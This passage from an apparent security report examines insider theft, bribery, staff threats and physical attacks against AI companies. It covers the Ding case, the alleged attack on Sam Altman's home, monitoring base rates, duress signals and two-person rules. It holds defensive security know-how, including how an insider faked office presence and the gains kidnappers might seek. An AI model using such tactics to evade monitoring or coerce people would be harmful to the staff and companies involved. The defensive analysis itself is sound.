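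Caproasia's *Crypto Exchanges Binance & Kraken Defended Cyberattacks Including Bribes to Employees* (2025) reports that two of Coinbase's competitors resisted similar attempts. The same approach can evidently work at one company and not another, though it isn't clear which defences made the difference.

Ding did the copying alone, so he had no accomplice who might have reported him. In his August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went on for almost a year at one of the world's richest technology companies. An insider who steals alone, using access his job requires, may not need to be especially skilled.

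These cases are too few to show how often bribes work, but they suggest that reporting matters most when a sponsor has to approach someone, and that access limits and monitoring matter most when no approach is needed.

### Checks before hiring and limits afterwards

A developer should confirm that the same person applies, attends the interview and starts work. For remote staff, it should meet the applicant in person at least once, or have someone meet them and check their identity documents. It should contact former employers through numbers it has found itself, since an applicant can supply a friend's number instead. If a new hire asks for the laptop to be sent to a different address, the company should ask why, although there may be an innocent reason, such as a recent move.

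The same checks need to cover contractors, cleaners and suppliers' staff who have sensitive access. Coinbase's losses began with support workers, whom a company might think too junior to vet carefully. Checks slow hiring, and a good researcher with several offers may not wait a month.

Hiring checks also go out of date. Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first upload. Aviv Nahum, whose company Above Security sells software for detecting insiders, told the Wall Street Journal that verifying someone's identity and then trusting them misses threats that develop over time. He has a commercial interest in this view, but Ding's case supports it. Nuclear sites use personnel reliability programmes to keep reassessing staff in sensitive jobs.

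John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, advised AI developers to start by listing their proprietary data and who can reach it, according to Axios. A developer can then limit each worker's access to what the job requires. A support worker, for instance, could open a customer's record only while handling that customer's request, and could open only a limited number of records each day. A bribed worker could still copy some records, but a gang would have to bribe many more people to get as many as it could without these limits. Customers would sometimes wait longer because the worker couldn't look at a related account.

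Limiting access by role is less effective against someone like Ding, whose work required the files he stole. A developer needs two-person authorisation for its most valuable assets, so that even an employee whose job requires access can't copy them alone. New employees can start with little access and gain more as their work requires it.

### Making it easy to report an approach

A recruiter has to reveal himself to the employee he approaches. If the employee reports him, the company can warn other staff and call the police, and the sponsor may lose his intermediary.

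Suppose a recruiter approaches employees one at a time until someone accepts or reports him. Each employee accepts with probability *a*, reports him with probability *r*, and otherwise refuses and says nothing. If their decisions are independent, his chance of success is *a* / (*a* + *r*).

If each employee an attacker approaches has a 5 per cent chance of accepting a bribe and a 20 per cent chance of reporting the offer, he succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If the company raises the reporting rate to 60 per cent, his chance falls to about 8 per cent, even though staff are just as likely to accept. Halving the acceptance rate, with reporting still at 20 per cent, would lower it only to 11 per cent. The example assumes that one report ends the campaign. Coinbase's experience shows that a report won't end it if the company treats each incident as a separate case of misconduct.

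Staff may hesitate to report an approach because it might have been innocent or came from a friend, or because they have already accepted dinner or answered a question they should have refused. The Tesla employee reported Kriuchkov after meeting him, and a company that punishes people for such meetings will hear about fewer of them. Companies should therefore not punish anyone for a prompt, honest report, even if it reveals their own mistake. This protection can't extend to someone who has sold files for a year, but he should still have a reason to come forward before he sells more.

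Employees need one number or chat contact to report a suspicious approach, and an answer within hours from someone who knows what to do. They should not have to prove that the stranger was a spy, or go through a manager who may be his next target. The security team should keep the report confidential and tell the employee afterwards what happened, since people who hear nothing may not bother to report again.

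The employee should stop negotiating and keep any messages. Playing along to collect evidence is dangerous, and the police should decide whether it is worth the risk. Carlin says the FBI's regional offices also brief AI developers on the threats they face. A security team can use these briefings to get to know the local agents before it needs them.

A developer could pay staff who report approaches from criminals, but the payment would rarely match a $1 million bribe, and a large one might tempt people to make up approaches. Modest rewards and public thanks, where the employee wants them, seem safer. Tesla's case cost the company little compared with the $4 million the gang had hoped to extort, and the restitution covered about $15,000 of staff time.

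### What OpenAI tells its staff

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all warn staff about spies, and OpenAI also teaches everyday precautions, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Mint. OpenAI tells employees not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy filters on their screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards after use in case someone has recruited the kitchen or cleaning staff. It repeats the advice often, including on Slack.

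Some sessions cover "honey pots", agents who use sex or romance to get close to a target. Trainers tell a story about an American diplomat in Russia to teach staff that a determined recruiter who fails once will try something else. In the story, spies sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, and after he turned her away they sent a red-haired woman and then a young man.

The simple habits are worth teaching because they take almost no effort and make employees harder to pick out. But the seduction story could leave staff watching for the wrong thing. Kriuchkov was an old acquaintance who got in touch on WhatsApp, and Ding received a job offer. Training should give at least as much time to consulting fees, flattering invitations and recruiters who ask detailed questions about current work. It should also have staff practise making a report, so that an employee who recognises a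 spy knows whom to call.

NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* reports that Jacob Coxon, who used to work at OpenAI and Anthropic, is 90 per cent certain that spies have already infiltrated the big AI companies, but it gives no evidence for this figure. The Tesla and Coinbase cases show that criminals do approach employees, which is reason enough for a developer to train its staff.

### Debts and threatened relatives

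Money troubles, an addiction or a family illness can make an otherwise honest employee easier to recruit. A company can offer confidential advice and emergency loans, ideally through an outside service, so that asking for help doesn't automatically alert a manager. The security team may still need to know if the employee has access to model weights. The company should tell staff this in advance, or they will feel tricked and stop using the service.

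Contractors are often the cheapest people to bribe, though well-paid engineers can also be vulnerable after gambling losses or an expensive divorce. A developer that pays support workers a few thousand dollars a year and lets them read sensitive records is relying on their honesty, because a criminal can easily offer them more than they earn. Better pay would help, but a rich sponsor could still offer more, so the developer also has to limit what each worker can open.

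If an employee's relatives have been threatened, the company should bring in the police and, where the relatives live abroad, people who know what protection is realistic there. It can also move the employee to less sensitive work for a while, on full pay and with her agreement if possible. This protects the company and lets her truthfully tell the people threatening her that she no longer has what they want. If she loses pay or promotion as a result, the next employee who is threatened will keep quiet.

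The security consultant Randy Watt told the Journal that attackers may also look for personal information they can use to blackmail staff. An employee who can tell the security team about an affair or an old conviction without losing her job is much harder to blackmail. The team has to guard such information closely, since a file of employees' secrets would be very useful to a blackmailer.

### Monitoring without accusing hundreds of people

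Monitoring compares what people do with what their jobs normally require. Warning signs include an engineer opening projects she doesn't work on, large uploads to personal accounts and logins from unexpected places. Google compared the locations of employees' network logins with their use of door passes. Prosecutors say that while Ding was in China, he got a colleague to scan his pass so he would appear to be in the office. Surveillance footage later exposed this, but nobody had reason to look at it until Google was already investigating him.

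Even an accurate monitoring system will mostly flag innocent people, because insiders are rare. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are insiders. The system catches 80 per cent of insiders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 4 insiders and about 250 innocent people, so only about 1.6 per cent of the people it flags will be insiders.

| Method | Insiders found, on average | Innocent people flagged | Insiders as a share of those flagged |
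|---|---|---|---|
| The test above | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |
| A test that wrongly flags only 0.5% | 4 | 25 | 14% |
| The first test, then a second of equal accuracy for those flagged | 3.2 | 12.5 | 20% |

The last row assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes. This is optimistic, because both may flag an engineer who works odd hours for a good reason. The second test also misses another insider in most cases.

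If each flag took ten hours to investigate, following up the first test would take about 2,500 hours, well over a year of one person's work. Repeating this every month would be impractical. It would also damage trust, and staff who feel suspected may be less willing to report a real attempt to bribe or pressure them.

When someone's activity is flagged, the company should first check quietly whether their work explains it. Most cases should end there, without an interview or a mark on anyone's record. Investigators can look harder when several unrelated signs, such as a large upload and an undeclared job at a competitor, point to the same person. The company can also concentrate on the small group with access to its most valuable assets, because there are fewer people to check and a missed insider would do more harm.

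These numbers apply equally to personality tests and lie detectors. US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors anyway. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios that preventing every insider theft is nearly impossible without watching employees constantly. A developer can still reduce how much a single insider can take.

### When someone leaves

The weeks around a resignation are risky. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of files from an internal server before he left. Justice Department prosecutors said he "took a trade secret on his way out the door". In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $756,000 to Waymo, the company that had grown out of the project. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

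Ding's main series of uploads ended nearly eight months before he resigned, so a check of only his last few weeks would have missed most of the theft. When someone with access to sensitive research leaves, the company should review at least the last year of their activity. It has to keep its logs that long, and should limit who can read them.

A suspicious transfer by a current employee should trigger the same review. Google discovered the December upload and accepted Ding's signed assurance, then took three weeks to find his earlier uploads. If it had searched his full history on the first day, it could have cut off his access before he resigned. An employee's statement that he has deleted the files can be useful in court, but it doesn't show where else he has stored them.

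Staff should declare outside jobs and company holdings each year. A dishonest employee will lie, but hiding a post as chief executive of another company is then a clear breach, and the employer can act on it without first proving theft. Former employees should keep the number for reporting approaches, because recruiters may find them easier to befriend than current staff.

### Whether to restrict foreign nationals

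Several Trump administration officials have called AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals a security weakness, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Their strongest argument is that China can coerce them, because its intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work and the government can put pressure on relatives who still live there. Supporters of restrictions can also cite Ding, a Chinese national who took Google's files and hoped to build a company in China, although Chhabria found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government.

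One argument against restrictions is that developers would lose talented staff. China supplies many of the world's best AI researchers, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals. A developer that excluded foreign nationals might not be able to replace them, and some would go to work for its competitors, possibly in China.

Nationality is also a very crude test. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 staff in the earlier example come from one country, and 3 of the 5 insiders are among them. Staff from that country would be six times as likely as other staff to be insiders, but 997 of them would be innocent. Dismissing all 1,000 would still leave two insiders, and a sponsor could bribe someone else.

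Money can tempt people of any nationality. Williams had worked for Australian intelligence before he sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker. The Tesla employee who turned in Kriuchkov was himself a Russian immigrant, according to Fortune. Kriuchkov may have approached him partly because of that background, and a rule against Russian staff could have removed the person who stopped the attack. This is only one case, but it shows why a company needs the trust of the employees foreign recruiters are most likely to contact.

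Suspecting staff because of their origin can destroy that trust. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, after critics complained that it treated researchers of Chinese descent as suspects. Abdulrahman Alfozan's arrest could lead colleagues to distrust other Saudis, though prosecutors have not charged him with spying.

US law limits how private companies can screen staff by nationality. Civil rights law forbids most employers to discriminate by national origin, and immigration law forbids them to reject citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. Exceptions apply where a law or government contract requires citizens. Export rules, by contrast, can restrict a foreign national's access to controlled technology, because showing it to him in the United States may count as exporting it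 to his country. These rules exempt permanent residents. Ding became one in 2021, so the rules would not have kept him away from Google's files when he began copying them in 2022.

Nationality is a poor guide to which employees would take a bribe from hired criminals, and limits on access protect against staff of any nationality. The case for restricting staff by nationality is stronger for work that a hostile state would make a top priority, because such a state could realistically put pressure on employees' relatives. Even then, a developer can ask all staff in the most sensitive jobs the same questions about relatives, debts and foreign contacts, and decide based on the answers. This is slower than a ban and more intrusive for everyone, but it would also cover risks unrelated to nationality, such as an American engineer's gambling debts.

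## Protecting staff and their families from violence

Limits on access to files don't protect the staff who work with them. Attackers may want to frighten researchers, hurt executives, or force engineers to use their access, and can do this at the victims' homes, where the developer's defences are weakest. In the most serious known case, a man allegedly tried to kill Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026.

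### The attack on Sam Altman's home

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn account, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses owned by Sam Altman at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Security staff put the fire out, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). At about 5 a.m. Moreno-Gama reached OpenAI's headquarters, three miles away, and hit the glass doors with a chair. Guards said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him with more incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was hurt.

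He was also carrying a document he had apparently written. It said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, urged others to commit similar crimes, and listed names and addresses that seemed to belong to the chief executives, board members and investors of AI companies. Another part discussed humanity's "impending extinction". The document ended with a letter to Altman in case he survived. The same day, Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college.

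Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which in US law includes incendiary devices. The first charge carries 5 to 20 years in prison and the second up to 10, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). State prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard at the house. The state charges carry 19 years to life, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

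Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His lawyer called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The authorities had not said by then whether Altman was at home during the attack, according to Associated Press' *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI*. In July the lawyer said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis. His diagnosis would allow him to seek treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not then pursuing this, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. At that point, no court had tried any of the charges.

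The FBI's account mentions no sponsor, payment or accomplice, but the FBI says it left out facts it didn't need for an arrest warrant, so these can't be ruled out. Still, the behaviour doesn't look like that of a hired attacker, who would want to get away unnoticed. Moreno-Gama allegedly put his name on the document, emailed it to people who knew him, and then went to a second site that had guards.

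A few days later, someone fired shots near Altman's home. Moreno-Gama was in jail, so he can't have been the shooter. The shooting may also have had nothing to do with Altman, and it would be a mistake to count it as a second attack on him without evidence of the motive.

### Threats against other staff

On 15 April a man got into Anthropic's lobby by following an employee who had swiped a badge. He showed a guard an envelope with a top executive's name on it, said the executive was "going to be killed", and said he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest, according to The Wall Street Journal, which obtained records of it.

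Police records seen by the newspaper describe other threats. In April, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children as "punishment" for what he said was the theft of his work. He said he had "no actual desire to physically harm anyone", and police did not arrest him. In June, Anthropic reported an Oklahoma man who, unable to reach a human to ask for a refund, had written that he would come to the office with a pistol.

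These cases point to ideology, personal grievances and sometimes mental illness as motives, and none of the published accounts mentions a sponsor. But people who announce a threat are easier to notice than people who have been paid to carry one out, so the records would probably look much the same if someone were also planning a hired attack. Prosecutors have proved in court that governments hire killers to attack other kinds of targets, and a developer can't rule out a hired attack on its own staff.

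Liferaft, a company that scans social media and the dark web on behalf of large businesses, says digital threats against AI chiefs and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May 2026, then fell somewhat in June. The published figure doesn't include the number of threats, so the rise could be from 10 to 70 or from 1,000 to 7,000. It combines threats against people with threats against buildings, and one angry person can post many times. News of the attack on Altman may also have prompted some of the posts. Liferaft sells monitoring, so it benefits when companies are worried, though it did report the fall in June.

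According to Equilar, a firm that analyses company filings, 38.1 per cent of technology companies in the S&P 500 share index disclosed spending on executive protection in 2025, up from 26.8 per cent in 2021. Palantir's spending rose by 150 per cent in a year to nearly $3 million, and Oracle's rose from $3 million to $5.6 million, most of it for Larry Ellison's homes. These figures are for 2025, before the April attack, so they don't show how companies responded to it. They also leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private companies, and give almost no information about the protection of ordinary researchers.

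### Deciding who is exposed

A developer can't give everyone a bodyguard. *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, a guide for AI whistleblowers posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the price of professional bodyguards in the low thousands of dollars for 24 hours. At an assumed $2,000 a day, guarding one person for a year would cost $730,000, and guarding 100 researchers $73 million. The developer therefore has to work out who is most exposed and which cheaper measures would help everyone else.

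Seniority alone is a poor guide to who is at risk. A junior researcher may become a target because she gave an interview, signed a controversial paper, or closed an abusive customer's account. A kidnapper may target someone almost unknown to the public because she can approve access to model weights. The list of people at risk should also include those whom attackers meet first, such as guards and receptionists.

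| Group | Why someone might attack them | Protection to start with |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and founders | They represent the company to the public | Guards, secured homes, planned travel |
| Staff who approve access to weights | Someone may try to coerce them | Private addresses, home alarms, duress signals, no power to act alone |
| Researchers and staff known to the public | They are easy to find and may have angered someone | Private addresses, home alarms, help with risky trips |
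| Guards and receptionists | They face an intruder before anyone else | Training, panic buttons, authority to lock the doors |

Families need the same protection as the employee because an attacker who finds the employee's home can reach everyone who lives there. One Anthropic security worker said online that his job in 2025 was to protect the chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said the job soon grew to include founders, other top executives and their families around the world, but he didn't mention researchers.

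Guards also deserve more attention than they usually get. Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* in September 2026 that guards at OpenAI and Anthropic had authorised a strike over pay. A union leader complained of wages of $22 an hour, or about $46,000 a year for full-time work. Anthropic responded by advising staff to work from home. This may be sensible for most of them, but it moves a threatened employee from a guarded office to a house that may have no guard. Low pay also makes it easier for a sponsor to bribe a guard.

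### Keeping home addresses private

Moreno-Gama's alleged list shows why staff addresses need protection. An attacker can often find an address through property records, people-search websites, company filings, old CVs or a relative's social media account. The security team should search for each exposed employee as a stranger would, then ask the websites to delete what it finds. California's Delete Act lets residents send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal information. The request doesn't erase public records, and information often reappears, so the team has to repeat the search every few months.

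A new address is easier to hide than an old one. An employee who is about to move can buy the house through a trust or company, use a separate postal address, and avoid giving the home address to shops and clubs. Someone who has lived in the same house for ten years may never remove every record of it. The company should explain this to employees in that position and spend more on securing their homes. It should also warn anyone whose name appears on a list like Moreno-Gama's, because deleting an address from a website doesn't remove it from copies people already have.

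Families can weaken this protection by accident, for instance by posting a photograph of the front door or a child's school uniform. Hours after the attack, Altman published a photo of his husband and their toddler. He wrote that they normally try to be private, but he hoped the picture "might dissuade the next person". The photo could make some people more sympathetic to him, but it also gives a determined attacker more information, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

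### Homes, offices and travel

A home security system needs to detect an intruder early and keep him out until help arrives. Suppose police take eight minutes to reach a house, and its doors would hold an attacker for five. If the alarm sounds only when he starts breaking down the door, the family is alone with him for three minutes. If a camera at the gate raises the alarm four minutes earlier, the police arrive while he is still outside. Better locks would also help, and so would a strong inner door that delays him a few more minutes.

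Fire complicates this plan, because a locked room may make a family safer from a gunman but could trap them if he sets the house alight. The room needs a second way out, and the family has to practise both hiding there and escaping the house. Smoke alarms, fire extinguishers and a clear space between the street and anything that burns easily cost little compared with guards. At Altman's house the fire stayed at the gate and people were awake to put it out, but most researchers would have neither a gate nor anyone awake.

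The Anthropic lobby incident shows how easily a stranger can follow an employee into an office. Turnstiles that admit one person per badge stop most of this, though they cause queues in the morning. Staff may feel rude not holding a door for someone, so the company has to make clear that nobody should hold one. An attack on one site should also put every other site on alert. Moreno-Gama allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters more than 80 minutes after the fire at the house, enough time to lock doors, call in more guards and warn other executives.

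Travel is risky when an attacker knows where someone will be and when. Conferences publish speakers' names and times, so their arrival and departure need the most planning. Anthropic's security managers have said that the monitoring service Samdesk gave them about an hour's warning that organisers had brought forward a protest near an executive's meetings. They sent the executive by another route to a hotel's service entrance. For staff without such a team, the whistleblowers' guide recommends varying routines, travelling with trusted company, and posting about a trip only after returning. A security specialist told The Wall Street Journal that AI companies increasingly discourage ordinary staff from wearing corporate logos. OpenAI also covers wearing logos in its training against spies.

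### Telling angry speech from preparation

Threat assessment means judging whether someone who has made threats is moving towards violence, and deciding what to do about it. Assessors pay more attention to what the person is doing than to how frightening the threats sound. Many people say violent things in anger and do nothing more. Someone preparing an attack usually has to choose a target, find out where that person will be, get a weapon and travel there, and each step may leave evidence.

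An assessor first tries to find out who the person is, what he is angry about and whether he has fixated on one employee. She then looks for steps toward an attack, such as searching for an address, buying a weapon, testing a building's security or writing a farewell message. Losing a job or stopping medical treatment can make an attack more likely, while having a family, a job or a good doctor can make one less likely. She needs to update the assessment as these circumstances change.

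In a 1999 study for the US Secret Service, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil examined 83 people known to have attacked a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949, or to have approached one intending to attack. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police, so a company that investigated only direct threats would have missed most of these people.

The case against Moreno-Gama fits this pattern, if the allegations are true. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, said he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, and one had been flagged as "ambiguous". The trip from Texas, the fuel and the addresses were stronger signs than his posts. By contrast, the job applicant who wrote about skinning children used far more alarming language, but the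 published account describes no preparations.

The evidence that threat assessment prevents attacks is much weaker than the evidence about how attackers behave. Fein and Vossekuil had no comparison group of people who bought a weapon or looked up an address and then did nothing, so their study can't show how well these signs predict violence. Attacks on public figures are also too rare for a simple before-and-after count to show whether threat assessment works. When an assessor intervenes and no attack follows, she can't tell whether she prevented one or the person was harmless.

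Anthropic says it tracks "concerning behavior over time" and that its security team already knew of several people involved in the incidents it reported to police. This suggests the team was watching some of the right people. An outsider judging the system would also need to know how many of the people the team tracks never do anything.

Assessors can often reduce a threat without the police. The Oklahoma man wanted a refund and to talk to a person, and a call from customer support might have calmed him. A company shouldn't teach customers that threats get faster service, so it is better to let them reach a person before they become that angry. Relatives can also help. Moreno-Gama's parents said they had been trying to get him effective treatment. A family in that position needs to know whom to call, and may hesitate if the only choice is the police.

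Threat assessment is less useful against a hired attacker, who has no grievance and little reason to write to his target, though his sponsor may have left angry messages. Staff and neighbours should therefore also report a car that keeps returning, a stranger asking about the family's routine, or a delivery nobody ordered. Khalid Mehdiyev repeatedly watched the home of the journalist Masih Alinejad before he was arrested with a loaded rifle, and a careful neighbour might have noticed him.

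A warning about someone else's plan, like the one in Anthropic's lobby, should be taken seriously even if the messenger seems confused. He may be delusional or making a threat of his own, but he may also have heard of a real plot or turned down the job himself. The guard should get his name, keep the envelope and call the security team. Anthropic says it instructs its guards to calm people down and not to detain them. This lowers the risk of a fight, but the team may have to identify the man later from video.

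### Duress signals and emergency calls

A duress signal lets someone under threat alert the company without the attacker noticing. It may be an ordinary phrase used in a phone call, or a second alarm code that appears to switch the alarm off while alerting the security team. Each household should choose its own phrase, because one shared by the whole company will soon leak. Whoever receives the signal must continue the conversation normally, since asking "are you in danger?" could get the caller hurt.

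Families should also agree on a question that only they can answer. Criminals can imitate a relative's voice with AI and claim to have kidnapped him, hoping to be paid before anyone checks. Asking the question can expose the trick within seconds. If nobody can reach the relative, the family should treat the call as real and contact the police.

In an emergency, staff should call the police first and then one company number that someone answers at any hour. The company can give the police details a frightened person might forget, such as the layout of the house and the number of children. If exposed employees agree, the company should introduce them to the local police beforehand. These introductions also help against false emergency calls, which some harassers make to get armed officers to raid a victim's home.

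People are more likely to use a signal they have practised. They will also set it off by accident, and if the company complains about false alarms, they will learn to hesitate before using it. Too many false alarms can also make the team that answers them hesitate, so each one needs a short review to find out what went wrong.

### Giving kidnappers nothing to gain

If one engineer can release a model's weights alone, a kidnapper needs to control only that engineer. The two-person rule that protects against bribery also protects engineers from kidnapping, because each one alone is less useful to a kidnapper. No kidnapping for model weights has been publicly reported, but kidnappers have seized cryptocurrency holders who could transfer large sums on the spot.

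Suppose a gang could sell stolen weights for $50 million and has a 40 per cent chance of seizing an engineer and forcing her to cooperate before anyone notices. The next table shows the average value of an attempt to the gang, before its costs. In the second row, the gang needs two engineers, and its chances with each are independent. In the third, it must then hold both for a day without anyone raising the alarm, and has a 10 per cent chance of doing so.

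| Rule for releasing the weights | Chance of success | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer can do it | 40% | $20 million |
| Two engineers in different places must approve | 16% | $8 million |
| Two must approve, and the system alerts the security team and waits a day | 1.6% | $0.8 million |

These numbers are invented, and the two kidnappings wouldn't be fully independent, because a gang that can carry out one is probably better than average at carrying out the other. In this example, the delay matters more than the second person. A cap on outgoing data has a similar effect, because the gang would have to keep its hostages hidden until the whole copy had left the network.

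The two-approval rule has to apply to the chief executive as well. If he can order staff to skip the second approval, attackers may only need to kidnap him or his child. The two approvers shouldn't live together or travel in the same car. The system should suspend the access of anyone who gives a duress signal or goes missing. It shouldn't show on the screen that access has been refused, because an attacker who sees this may harm the hostage.

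A developer should say publicly that no single person can release its model weights, because the rule can deter kidnappers only if they know about it. It should keep the approvers' names secret. Employees can then truthfully tell an attacker that they can't release the weights alone. The attacker may not believe them, and the rule doesn't help against someone who wants a ransom, revenge or an engineer's knowledge of research methods. But it removes one reason for violence, and it takes little extra effort if the developer already requires two approvals to guard against insiders.

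### Watching lawful critics

Monitoring that finds dangerous people can also collect information about people who only disagree with a company. Boguslaw claimed in September 2026 that Anthropic was building "an extensive monitoring system" to watch activists who oppose rapid AI development. He relied mainly on job advertisements and a podcast in which Anthropic's security managers talked about their work. One advertisement listed "activism" among the global threats to investigate, alongside terrorism, crime and spying by states. In the podcast, a manager said he wanted to move from reacting to incidents to predicting and preventing them, which Boguslaw called a "pre-crime" approach.

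Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment. Its closest public answer came earlier, in July, when it told The Wall Street Journal that its "person-of-interest process" follows concerning behaviour so that the company can catch escalation early. That describes a system based on what people do, but leaves unclear whether organising a protest could count as concerning behaviour.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Boguslaw's. It shows that Anthropic follows protests near its executives and offices and was willing to list activism alongside terrorism, but not that the company keeps files on peaceful campaigners. An hour's notice of a protest can help an executive avoid the crowd without anyone recording who was in it. Still, a campaigner who reads that advertisement has good reason to wonder whether the company keeps such files, and Anthropic could easily give a clear answer.

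Anthropic told police that a Claude user had written of buying a rifle and having Amodei "in his sights", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, which drew on a report in *The San Francisco Standard*. Anthropic did not give police the messages and, according to Boguslaw, cited an internal policy. The user said he had been joking, and police did not arrest him. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for the company because it could face serious liability if it stayed silent and someone died. He also expected that, as public hostility grows, AI companies would report more people who shouldn't be police targets.

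Reporting a threat that names both a weapon and a victim seems justified, whatever the user later says. Withholding the user's words from the police is harder to defend, because they then have to accept the company's interpretation. Under a better policy, the company would generally keep users' conversations private but give the police the threatening passages with the report.

A developer can keep its monitoring reasonable by opening a file only in response to a threat, an attempt to get close to an employee, or another specific act. The file should record the reason for opening it and have an expiry date, and someone outside the security team should review it. For protests, the team needs to know the time, place and likely size, but rarely names. With these limits, the team might miss someone dangerous. But even a company that had read every message on PauseAI's forum would have found only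 one ambiguous post by Moreno-Gama among those of many peaceful members.

A developer that watches campaigners closely could also lose useful warnings. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, another group that warns of AI's dangers, both condemned violence after the attack on Altman. Their members are more likely than a security team to notice when a fellow campaigner starts talking about killing people, but they may not report it to a company they believe is keeping files on them.

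### Threats against critics and whistleblowers

Some people say threats have come from inside the industry. *How to Stay Healthy and Well* says the leader of a major AI developer told its writer that other people might do unpredictable things to them out of love for the company, and that he couldn't control it. The writer took this as a threat the leader could later deny. They also say someone tried to break into their devices and home, and that they reported this to the police.

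Nobody has verified these claims. The guide doesn't name the leader or the company and includes no documents or recordings. It also hints that the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had criticised the company, might not have been suicide. It offers no evidence, and San Francisco's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide. The hint is a reason to treat the rest of the guide cautiously, though it doesn't show the writer is wrong about their own experience.

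Some of the guide's advice is sound either way. It recommends telling the police early, staying close to trusted friends, and sharing sensitive information with a lawyer and several other people so that "nothing should disappear with you alone". Silencing one person then achieves little, much as kidnapping one engineer achieves little when two must approve a release. The guide adds that a whistleblower who announces such an arrangement shouldn't reveal whom the information concerns, because that person's enemies might attack the whistleblower to get the information published.

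A developer can reduce the risk that its own people threaten a critic. It can require a lawyer's approval before anyone hires a private investigator, forbid the security team from looking for a critic's home address unless there is a specific threat, and let outsiders report intimidation directly to the board. Aviram Azari's clients paid for "intelligence gathering", and his hackers broke into the accounts of climate campaigners. An executive who hires someone to investigate a critic should therefore have to explain exactly what the investigator will do.

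## Lessons from nuclear sites, pathogen laboratories, chip makers and other fields

Nuclear plants, pathogen laboratories, chip makers, cryptocurrency firms and animal research companies have all dealt with determined attackers or dishonest insiders. AI developers can learn from what they tried. However, serious attacks are rare in most of these fields, so it is hard to prove that a particular defence prevented one.

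### Nuclear sites

Nuclear operators fear that attackers will steal material for a bomb, or damage a reactor badly enough to release radiation. No site can prepare for every conceivable attack, so regulators define the strongest one it must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian plants, requires certain facilities it licenses to defend against the threat it sets, according to the NRC's *Design-basis threat (DBT)*. Its rules have included such threats since 1979. The opening section of the current regulation, eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, covers both sabotage and theft.

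The public text describes the attackers in general terms. It mentions handheld automatic weapons and explosives, but not how many attackers a plant must expect. The attackers may have help from an insider, who may only pass on information or may open doors and switch off alarms. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress ordered a revision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, plants have had to prepare since 2007 for several teams attacking from more than one direction. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that the new version covers attacks by land, by water and over the internet, but not from the air. The NRC left air attacks to the military, and another of its rules excuses plants from defending themselves against foreign governments, so a plant's managers know which attacks they are not responsible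 for stopping.

An AI developer could write a similar description in a page. It might assume ten skilled hackers with $1 million and six months, an engineer they have bribed who has access to the weights, and two men who could threaten her colleagues at home. RAND's levels are a good starting point, though they don't combine such attackers. The security team can test its defenses against the description, and the board can see which attacks it has decided not to stop.

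The method has two weaknesses. A written description of the threat goes out of date, as the NRC's did in 2001, when it still assumed one small group of attackers. And a nuclear plant's regulator writes the description, but an AI developer that writes its own can save money by assuming weak attackers. An outside reviewer should at least read the description and say whether it is realistic.

### Mock attacks and checks on staff

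American nuclear plants test their guards with "force-on-force" exercises. A team plays the attackers described in the design basis threat and tries to reach equipment whose destruction would damage the reactor. Both sides carry weapons that fire lasers instead of bullets, and referees decide who has been hit. A 2005 law requires an exercise at each plant at least once every three years, and a plant that fails must correct the weakness.

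In the 1990s these exercises exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested, all of which had approved security plans. But they can also make security look better than it is. In 2003 Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that plants had put more guards on duty for the exercises than on a normal day, and that the mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics and sometimes carried rubber guns. Plants also knew the date months in advance.

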